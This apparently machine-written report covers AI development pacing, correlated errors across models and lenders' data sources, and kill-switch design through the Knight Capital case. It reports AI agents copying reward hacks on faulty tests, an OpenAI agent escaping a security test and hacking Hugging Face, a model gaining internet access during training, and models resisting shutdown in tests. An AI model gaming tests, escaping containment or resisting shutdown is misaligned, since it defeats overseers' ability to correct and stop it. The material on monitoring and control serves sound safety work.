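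In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this among Anthropic's voluntary first steps and proposes laws that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors.

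Amodei suggests that the law set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between this and Anthropic's own wait to pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors. He has said Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

Anthropic's rule limits how soon an untested model can affect its successors. It doesn't reduce the company's overall reliance on Claude, because earlier Claude models can keep writing the code. It also covers only capabilities research, so the company could use a new model for safety research from the first day.

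In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) doubts that 14 days is enough. If six more generations of Claude led to an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop, the waits would add only 84 days in total. He assumes six generations for this calculation but thinks the number may be much too high.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more favourable. Using a forecasting model, he estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These are middle estimates from a very wide range. Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique now. This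 seems right, because a company that has never held back a new model may not know which of its teams and tools would start using it automatically.

The delay also means that if 14 days of testing reveal a serious flaw, Anthropic can fix it before the model has shaped anything else. How often that would happen is unknown, and some problems take longer to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the examples of flaws that arise when many copies of a model work together, or when one works on a long task.

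Developers could also exploit the wording of a waiting rule. Anthropic's waiting period starts after training, so a developer could use an unfinished version of a model before then. A developer could also release a series of small improvements and say that none of them advanced the frontier.

annawang proposes a stricter design. The developer would file a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact contents, with an outside auditor. For a set number of days afterwards it could use that version only for safety testing. The fingerprint would stop the developer from testing one version and then using another. The rule would apply as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, which would make small steps less useful as a way round it. In an emergency, the auditor could release a version early to deal with a specific incident.

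Training could continue during the wait. If each submission paused training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

In September 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power.

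A fixed number of days is easier for an outsider to check, but the days can pass without anyone learning much about the model. Requiring evidence avoids this, but somebody must then judge whether the evidence is good enough, and a company eager to continue may be too easily satisfied.

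## Do several models or sources check one another?

A lender may buy a second credit bureau's file for large loans, or refer a case for review when two risk models disagree. These checks protect the lender only if the two files or models are wrong about different applicants. If both are wrong about the same person in the same way, they agree and nobody looks further. Models or sources have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

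### What averaging can achieve

Suppose a company averages the estimates of *n* equally accurate, unbiased models. If s² is each model's error variance and *r* is the correlation between any two models' errors, then:

**error variance of the average = s² × [r + (1 − r) / n]**

When the models' errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), averaging three models leaves 33% of one model's error variance. When *r* is 0.6, it leaves 73% (0.6 + 0.4/3). Adding models shrinks only the second term, so even a thousand would leave just over 60%.

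Correlated errors do more harm when one model is less accurate than the other. The fictional lender's two risk models have error variances of 1 and 4. When their errors were independent, the best weight on the better model was 0.8. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the weaker model would be zero. At any higher correlation, giving it a positive weight would make the estimate worse than using the better model alone.

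The weaker model could still help the lender notice a fault, especially if its errors are correlated with the other model's. Two models that usually err together differ by a steadier amount, so a sudden change in one stands out. With a correlation of 0.5, chance would typically move the average gap over a day's 40 applications by about 0.27 points, compared with 0.35 points for independent models.

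### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to improve reliability by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat. The researchers ran each program on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a trusted reference version.

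Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Given each program's failure rate, only about 126 such cases would be expected if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers who had never spoken to each other had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot 180 degrees. The shared failures involved both universities, so separating the teams had not been enough to prevent them from making the same errors.

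Voting would still have helped a great deal. The published counts imply that if three programs chosen at random had voted, at least two would have failed together on about 37 cases in a million, compared with about 700 for the average program alone. Voting would therefore have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19, but the rate would have been more than 30 times the roughly one in a million expected if the programs had failed independently.

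These programs were short and written by students, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every application. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, so the question has become practical again.

### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

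Some of that agreement is unsurprising, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But whatever its cause, the agreement will mislead a company that treats it as a sign of correctness.

Two 2026 papers also found that models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, averaging the three would leave 85% of one model's error variance. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and averaging three people at 0.2 would leave 47%. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

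Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge such things as whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that would give the same error variance is:

**effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2**

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the main set of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another set, the panel scored 77.7% and the best model 84.2%. The panel was more reliable when all nine models agreed, with 91% of those answers correct, but nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together.

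Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs implied only about 2.3%. Some problems are apparently too hard for every model, and comparing two models at a time doesn't reveal how many. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. Newer models will fail on fewer of them, but the remaining failures may overlap even more if Kim and colleagues are right that more accurate models make more similar errors.

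Asking one model the same question repeatedly removes only the random variation between its answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates this variation from a model's average error on each question. The average error was largely common to all the models, and in three of four sets of estimation questions, combining 14 or 15 models reduced it by no more than 4%.

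### Voting on answers and searching for errors

How a company uses its extra models matters at least as much as how many it has. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer was outvoted whenever only a minority of the models gave it.

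When several models search for errors, one model's discovery counts even if all the others missed it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. Somebody still has to check everything the systems flag, and Litvak did not measure how many false alarms they raised.

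All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The example lender would have the same difficulty if it used a second language model to check the first one's file summaries. It would have to give the second model the full file and ask it specifically what the summary had left out.

A second model also has to be good at reviewing. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scored reviewers on how well they found real defects without raising false alarms. The strongest outside reviewers scored about 32% and the best self-review setup scored 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. The weakest outside reviewers scored 24 to 27%, no better than a simple self-review. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms were a new kind of mistake that seemed to come from gaps in their own knowledge, such as flagging a real software feature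 as non-existent.

### Agents that see one another's work

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, often share a record of what each has done, and this can destroy any independence they had. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. The share of agents that cheated was 7% among those working alone, 4% among those that saw only honest work, and 94% among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

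Cheating can spread even when a reviewer catches nearly all of it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record (about a third) went on to cheat themselves.

In networks of 256 agents working on programming problems with faulty tests, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, against 2% of the rest. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was a programming problem of this kind, so it is unknown whether agents reviewing loan files would copy one another as readily.

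Honest agents could reduce cheating by posting warnings. In one test, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents still cheated.

A company that wants agents to check each other should make each one record its answer before it can read the others', as the example lender does with its underwriters. It should also remove rejected work from the shared record, because labelling it as rejected isn't enough.

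### Three credit bureaus

Comparing separate data sources can reveal a fault in one of them. Equifax (2022), one of the three large American credit bureaus, said that a coding error had affected some credit scores between 17 March and 6 April of that year. The CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, found that the company had put "test code" into a live scoring server.

KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* cites an alert from Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, that about 12% of the scores released in that period might be wrong. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more, and that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. Both accounts could be right if most of the errors were small. In January 2025 the regulator ordered Equifax to pay $15 million for both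 the wrong scores and its poor handling of consumers' disputes.

Freddie Mac sent its alert on 1 June, eight weeks after Equifax had fixed the error. A lender that used only Equifax could easily have learned of the problem from that alert. A lender that also bought scores from a second bureau could have compared them, but the error would have been harder to spot than a fault that shifts all of the example lender's estimates. If 12% of scores fall by 25 points, the average falls by only 3. If the gap between two bureaus' scores for the same person typically varies by 20 points, the lender would need about 400 applications, or ten working days, to be confident that something had changed. The Equifax error lasted only 15 working days. If half the wrong scores had risen and half had fallen by the same amount, the average would not have moved, so the lender should also count unusually large gaps.

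American mortgage lenders commonly pull reports from all three bureaus. Two reports can reveal a disagreement, and a third helps show which one differs from the other two. Comparing reports doesn't help if a bank sends the same false late payment to every bureau, and a bureau may not correct the error even if the consumer disputes it. In its order, the CFPB (2025) found that when consumers disputed an entry, Equifax routinely did no more than follow the instructions of whoever had supplied it.

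The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Freddie Mac and its larger counterpart Fannie Mae, has been considering whether to require fewer credit reports. According to Sinnock (2026), in *Pulte*, FHFA director Bill Pulte has called the credit bureaus "cartel-like" and wants them to cut costs, while their trade group says three reports protect the industry. In early October 2026, National Mortgage News (2026), in *Pulte's FHFA to ease credit data rule for Fannie, Freddie*, expected an announcement as soon as 12 October, and Sexton (2026), in *FHFA’s Pulte expected to announce move to bi-merge credit checks*, expected the agency to reduce the number of reports from three to two. In mid-October, the mortgage blog The Deal Doctor (2026), in *Tri-Merge Is on the Clock. Here’s What Changes for Your Buyers*, still described the agency as weighing two reports or one.

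Whalen (2026), in *Pulte's VantageScore push misses the real fix*, argues that bureaus would have to clean up their files if lenders could choose how many credit reports to buy. But using fewer reports would also change the scores. Finkelstein (2026), in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*, reports that Bank of America's analysts find consumers' scores rise when lenders pull only two reports. Dropping a report doesn't make anyone more likely to repay, so a lender that kept its old cut-off would accept riskier borrowers.

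To save money, a lender could buy the extra reports for only a random tenth of applicants. It could still notice a fault across a whole bureau, though more slowly. It would miss most errors in individual files.

### Blending hurricane models

Insurers can rely on one catastrophe model or combine several. In 2011 the vendor RMS revised its American hurricane model, which sharply changed the loss estimates of insurers that used it. Some insurers have since blended estimates from different vendors, although most of Bermuda's large insurers still rely on one vendor.

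Suppose two models each estimate that a severe hurricane would cost an insurer $100 million, and one vendor then raises its figure to $160 million. An insurer that used only that model would need 60% more money to cover the loss. An insurer that averaged the two models would need 30% more, or $130 million. But if the revision was right, the average is still $30 million too low. Averaging reduces the effect of one vendor's revision, but it doesn't show which vendor is correct.

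The blend also hides the disagreement. A director who sees only $130 million can't tell whether both models produced roughly that number or one estimated $100 million and the other $160 million. An insurer should report the separate estimates beside the blend. Even close agreement may be weak evidence that the estimates are right if both vendors fitted their models to the same records of past storms.

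### When competitors share a model

The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party blames part of the 2008 financial crisis on this kind of uniformity. It says the whole mortgage-backed securities industry used more or less the same models before the crisis because credit rating agencies had made them standard.

In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described how companies that share an algorithm can be collectively worse off, even if the algorithm is more accurate than their own judgment. Researchers call this sharing *algorithmic monoculture*.

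In an invented example, two employers each hire one person from the same three candidates, one of whom is excellent. They pick in random order. An algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 75% of the time, second 5% and last 20%. Each employer's own recruiters are less accurate, ranking that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, but their errors are independent of the other employer's.

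| Who uses the algorithm | Chance of hiring the excellent candidate |
|---|---|
| Neither employer | 44% each |
| One employer | 53% for that employer, 39% for the other |
| Both employers | 40% each |

Each employer does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, they are worse off than if neither had, because both pass over a candidate whom the algorithm wrongly ranks last. Together they miss the excellent candidate 20% of the time, compared with 12% when their recruiters judge separately.

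Kim and colleagues tested the theory with language models that rated real résumés in simulated job markets. Employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. They did best when each used one of the latest models, even though the errors of these models were more correlated than those of randomly chosen ones. So greater accuracy can outweigh the harm from correlated errors.

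When 20 employers each used a different model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently at random, 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from.

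### Which differences matter

A different supplier is the easiest difference to buy, and it helps less than its popularity suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false statement. If *p* and *q* are the two models' rates of accepting false statements, then:

**rate at which both accept = pq + r × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]**

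In one of the study's tests, using models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If the example lender had two models that each wrongly approved 10% of bad applications, that reduction would lower the share that both approve from 4.2% to 3.3%. A second model from the same family that wrongly approved only 5% would lower it to 2.9%. In the study's data, shared mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9% in one version of the test and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% in another. The study used only models with publicly available weights.

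Using a different method doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models grading work repeated nearly all the confident errors made by another kind of judging model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by using how well models' answers compress together to measure how differently the models construct text. In a majority vote, groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

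Similar training data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but none of these studies isolates it. It is safer for a company to check a model against facts that someone else collected in another way. For example, contradicting the income on an application takes a separate source such as a payroll record, because a second model reading the same application has only the same stated figure to work from.

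People are probably a more independent check than another language model, provided they decide before seeing the model's answer. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes and the models about 2.2 to 2.5, although the answer key was itself the majority view of 100 people. Human and machine errors can still overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI, and proposes that hospitals check whether clinicians and models fail on the same cases.

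### Testing on known failures

The example lender can run such a check itself, using 1,000 applications that it knows it should refuse, some from past defaults and others with planted faults such as a false income. Suppose its current score approves 100 of them, a candidate second score also approves 100, and both scores approve 40 of the same applications. The second score would then catch about 60% of the first one's mistakes, or between 50% and 70% allowing for chance. If the two scores made their mistakes independently, they would both approve only about ten of the same applications.

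The lender also needs good applications in the test, so that a score that would reject every applicant can't pass. The lender should put some faults in inputs the scores share, such as the credit bureau file, since two scores that fail separately on ordinary cases may fail together when the file is wrong.

Before paying for software that chooses between models, a company can also use one set of cases with known answers to calculate the most it could gain by combining them. In one of Chen's tests, the best of 15 models was right on 92.3% of questions and at least one was right on 96.7%, so no vote or rule for choosing between them could gain more than 4.4 percentage points over the best model. Software trained to pick the right model for each question gained about half a point at best.

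If the lender has no known answers to check against, it can look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models mark both statements as true, they share an error, and the lender can detect it without knowing which statement is correct. The test misses cases where both models mark only the false statement as true, so passing it doesn't show that the models are independent.

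The results apply only to the versions tested. A vendor's update can make two models more alike without changing either one's accuracy, so the lender should keep the test cases private and rerun them after every update.

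## What must a switch-off mechanism do?

Tests and second sources can reveal that a model has gone wrong, but the losses continue until somebody stops it. A *switch-off mechanism*, often called a kill switch, is the technology, authority and procedure for stopping a system from affecting decisions. The authority and procedure matter as much as the technology, because staff who are able to stop a system may not know when they are allowed to.

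### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer wanted, and the company lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. It is an SEC settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

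Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote new router code to replace Power Peg, a feature it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A setting that had once switched on Power Peg would now switch on the new code.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which could still run but would no longer stop once the order was filled.

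In late July 2012 a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened at 9:30, Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders for each one after filling it. This led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account held trades from several sources.

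Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders reaching those servers then activated Power Peg there too.

The technicians could have stopped the losses, which averaged about $10 million a minute, by disconnecting the router before looking for the cause. They undid the latest change instead, an understandable mistake because that is a sensible response to many faults. The SEC concluded that Knight should have told its technicians clearly when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

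### What has to stop

Preventing new outputs is usually the easiest part. If the fictional example lender switches off its credit score, no new applicant will get one. But some loans that the score helped to approve won't have been paid out yet, and the lender's pricing formula will still use the scores stored in borrowers' records. The lender has to hold those loans and mark the stored scores as unusable. After a fault lasting 30 working days, it would have to find 1,200 stored scores.

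Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 because of leftover test data. It had used the data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and one trading desk's software was still using it to generate price quotes on Monday morning. Knight had no way to check whether its systems were relying on stale data.

To find stored outputs quickly, a company needs a list of every system that reads each model's outputs. It should also store the time and the model's version with each output, so that staff can discard faulty outputs and keep the rest.

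Some effects will remain after everything has stopped. Knight ended the 45 minutes holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and its loss came from those positions. The switch-off procedure should therefore name someone to deal with completed trades or loans while others work on the fault.

### Levels between full speed and off

If a full stop is the only option, staff may hesitate to use it when the evidence is weak. The example lender could give them several levels of shutdown.

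| Level | What the lender does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Uses the score for at most 20 applications a day | Approvals have changed and nobody knows why |
| Restrict | Ignores the score for one group, such as self-employed applicants | The fault seems confined to that group |
| Suspend | Hides the score from underwriters but keeps computing it | A fault is likely but its cause is unknown |
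| Shut down | Disconnects the supplier's feed | The feed is corrupting other systems or may have been hacked |

Suspending the score, unlike shutting it down, lets the lender keep comparing the hidden scores with other evidence and see when they return to normal. At every level, the lender also needs to decide in advance how it will handle applications that no longer use the score.

### When to stop

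Suppose staff believe there is a probability *p* that a system is faulty. If they stop it needlessly, the company loses C in delayed work and missed sales. If they fail to stop a real fault, the company loses L, the extra damage that stopping would have prevented. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*) × C and the expected cost of continuing is *p* × L. Stopping is cheaper when *p* × L is greater than (1 − *p*) × C, which gives the rule:

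**stop when p > C / (C + L)**

If a needless stop costs the example lender $20,000 and a missed fault costs $180,000, the threshold is 20,000 / (20,000 + 180,000), or 10%. Staff should stop the system when they think the chance of a fault is above 10%, even if it is probably working.

The threshold would have been far lower at Knight. If disconnecting the router needlessly would have cost $5 million in lost business (an invented figure), Knight should have disconnected it once the chance of a fault passed about 1%, because $460 million was at risk. Senior staff who could see large unexplained positions had much stronger evidence of a fault than that threshold required.

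Intermediate levels change the calculation. Suppose that throttling the lender's score would cost $4,000 if the score was fine and prevent half of the $180,000 loss if it was faulty. Throttling is then better than doing nothing once the probability of a fault exceeds 4,000 / (4,000 + 90,000), or about 4%. Going from a throttle to a full stop would cost another $16,000 if the score was fine and prevent the other $90,000 if it was faulty, so it makes sense above 16,000 / (16,000 + 90,000), or about 15%. The lender would therefore act earlier than under the 10% rule, but wait for more evidence before stopping completely.

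The rule assumes that staff must choose immediately. If they could settle the question in ten minutes, checking first might be worthwhile, provided the fault could do little damage in that time. Ten minutes hardly matters for a loan score that decides five applications an hour, but Knight lost an average of about $100 million every ten minutes.

### Triggers

A *trigger* is a preset condition that sets off a shutdown or a review. Knight had a suitable limit, $2 million on the account where the positions were building up, but no automated control enforced it. Staff had to watch a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, sent no alerts and lagged behind when trading was heavy. Knight accumulated about $2.5 million of unwanted positions per second on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

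Knight knew how to build such a control, since it automatically shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The SEC also noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check would also have helped with a different kind of fault, because it doesn't depend on how much money is at risk.

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how sensitive the trigger is. The example lender can base a trigger on the average daily gap between its two risk models, which normally moves by about 0.35 points through chance. A trigger set at three times that, about 1.06 points, would go off by chance roughly once every 370 working days. If real faults occur once every 500 working days, about 43% of alarms will be real. That is well above 10%, so the software could hide the score automatically.

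A more sensitive trigger, set at 0.7 points, would go off by chance about once every 22 working days. Only about 4% of its alarms would be real, so staff should investigate before stopping anything. Either trigger would go off on the first day of a 3-point fault, but the more sensitive one would help with smaller faults.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring the company's advanced models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A lender comparing two averages at the end of each day would need almost none.

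### Who may stop it

The person who runs a product is often the first to notice a problem, but may wait too long to stop it. Suppose a needless stop would cut the example lender's sales by $20,000, and the head of lending would answer for the full amount. A real fault would cost $180,000, but she would feel only a quarter of that, or $45,000, because the losses would appear months later and other departments would share them. Her threshold for stopping is therefore a 31% chance of a real fault (20,000 / (20,000 + 45,000)), while the company's is 10%.

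If she also expects blame for a false alarm, and minds that blame as much as another $30,000 of lost sales, her threshold rises to 53%, so she would keep using a score that she thought had a 50% chance of being broken.

A no-blame rule, under which nobody suffers for stopping a system in good faith, would bring her threshold back to 31%. It would go no lower, because she would still feel only part of the loss from a real fault, so the lender should also let someone outside the sales department stop the score without her permission. That person can be biased in the opposite direction. A risk officer who answered for the whole $180,000 but only a quarter of the lost sales would stop the score at under 3%. The lender can reduce both biases by agreeing on C and L beforehand and giving everyone the same threshold.

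Managers also need to expect false alarms. If staff stop a system whenever the chance of a fault is just over 10%, nearly nine in ten of those stops will be unnecessary. If almost every stop proves justified, the company is probably stopping its systems too late.

Whoever is on duty when a trigger goes off should be able to act alone, including at night. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to pause when staff are unsure, whereas at Knight the router kept running because staff were unsure.

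A deadline works only if people follow it. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures, states that the access was detected within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, the job should have stopped about two hours sooner.

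### Keeping the switch separate

A switch may fail if it depends on the system it is supposed to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for the company's research computers that avoids this problem. The system tracks every job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The software that runs the models carries out the halt, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop command in a job's program.

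Control Room also stops the models' output if Control Room itself breaks down. Engineers call this design *fail-closed*. It prevents a broken switch from leaving a dangerous model running, but it also interrupts work that had nothing wrong with it. A research laboratory can usually tolerate the interruption. A company that processes payments might prefer a switch that, when it fails, moves the work to an older system.

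OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats containment and monitoring as separate safeguards, which makes sense because a switch can't help until someone knows to use it.

The example lender could put its switch in the software that approves loans, where its own staff control it, instead of relying on the supplier to withdraw the score. The lender could then stop using the score even if the supplier's systems had been hacked or its website were down.

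Separation matters more for AI systems that act on their own, because they may try to avoid being shut down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes a supporter of new legislation who says some advanced models have done so in controlled tests.

### Confirming that it has stopped

Staff should confirm a stop by checking what the system does, because a switch can show "off" while copies of the model keep running. At the example lender, someone could submit a test application and make sure no score appears, then check the next day's decisions for any that used a score.

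They should also measure how long a stop takes, from the decision to switch off to the last output. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's 35-second delay comes from caching. The computers keep a temporary record of their permission to run a model, and they keep running it until they check that permission again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. A 35-second delay would be trivial for a loan score, but at Knight's average rate of loss it would have cost about $6 million.

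For OpenAI, though, the switch is a small part of the total delay. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying behaviour, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If each step took the full time, the model would run for about an hour and the final halt would take up only 1% of that, so faster alerts and decisions would help far more than a faster switch.

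### Keeping records and restarting

Before anyone tries to repair the system, the company should save the model, its settings, its recent inputs and outputs, and the log of who did what. A repair can destroy these records, which the company needs to explain the fault and identify the customers it affected. The company should store them where the faulty system can't alter them.

Restarting can cause a new failure. In one outage OpenAI reported, a protective circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computers to its models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the circuit breaker released the queue, all the changes ran at once and took several model-serving programs offline. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

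A five-day stop would leave the example lender with 200 waiting applications if its underwriters couldn't process them without the score. The lender should then recalculate the scores using current data and release the applications gradually.

Before restarting, the lender should find the cause of the fault and test the repair on the cases that went wrong. The head of lending has the most to gain from a restart, so someone else should approve it. If nobody can find the cause, the lender might still restart with a low daily limit and a more sensitive trigger, but only if a repeat of the fault would do little harm.

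In July 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused its advanced models on research jobs that could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It restarted the jobs in stages, examining them one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed changes. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still paused.

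### Drills

A company can't know whether its switch works, or how long it takes, without using it. The example lender could hide the score for an hour every three months without telling most of its staff beforehand. It handles about five applications in an hour. If underwriters make five more mistakes per 100 applications without the score, each drill costs about $500 on average.

The lender should run some drills at its busiest time and some when the usual person is away. It should record how long each step takes and whether any system still uses old scores. Staff should also practise the restart, because a drill that only turns the score off would miss problems like OpenAI's queue.

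Knight's $7.5 million loss shows that a drill can be dangerous if test data stays in use. Knight responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding the test data to a checklist. The repairs were reasonable, but the SEC criticised Knight for preventing only an exact repeat. Knight didn't ask whether its other systems could send orders by mistake, and one of them did so less than a year later.

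### Rules for trading firms

Knight was already subject to a rule intended to prevent such losses when Power Peg went wrong. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and any that would take a customer or the firm past preset credit or capital limits. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

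Knight's staff reviewed its controls and decided that they satisfied the rule. The staff mainly checked that the existing controls worked, and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. This was a drafting error, which he did not notice.

The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the fault had already cost, so it can have added little to Knight's reasons for avoiding another one. The settlement also required Knight to pay for an independent review, which may have been more useful because it covered the router and the company's response to incidents.

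The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, address a later stage, after orders have been sent. Article 12 requires "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unfilled orders on any or all of the markets it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order.

Knight would have needed both kinds of control. Cancelling unfilled orders would have done little while the router kept sending new ones, and it could not have reversed the 4 million trades that Knight's orders led to. An enforced capital limit would have blocked further orders. If Knight had traced each order, as the EU requires, staff might have learned sooner that the positions came from the router. OpenAI's Control Room differs from both because it stops a model's output whatever the reason, even if the model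 has not exceeded a financial limit.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI developers to be able to stop their models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack days earlier, as Rozen reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026).

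The bill text published by Lieu's office covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

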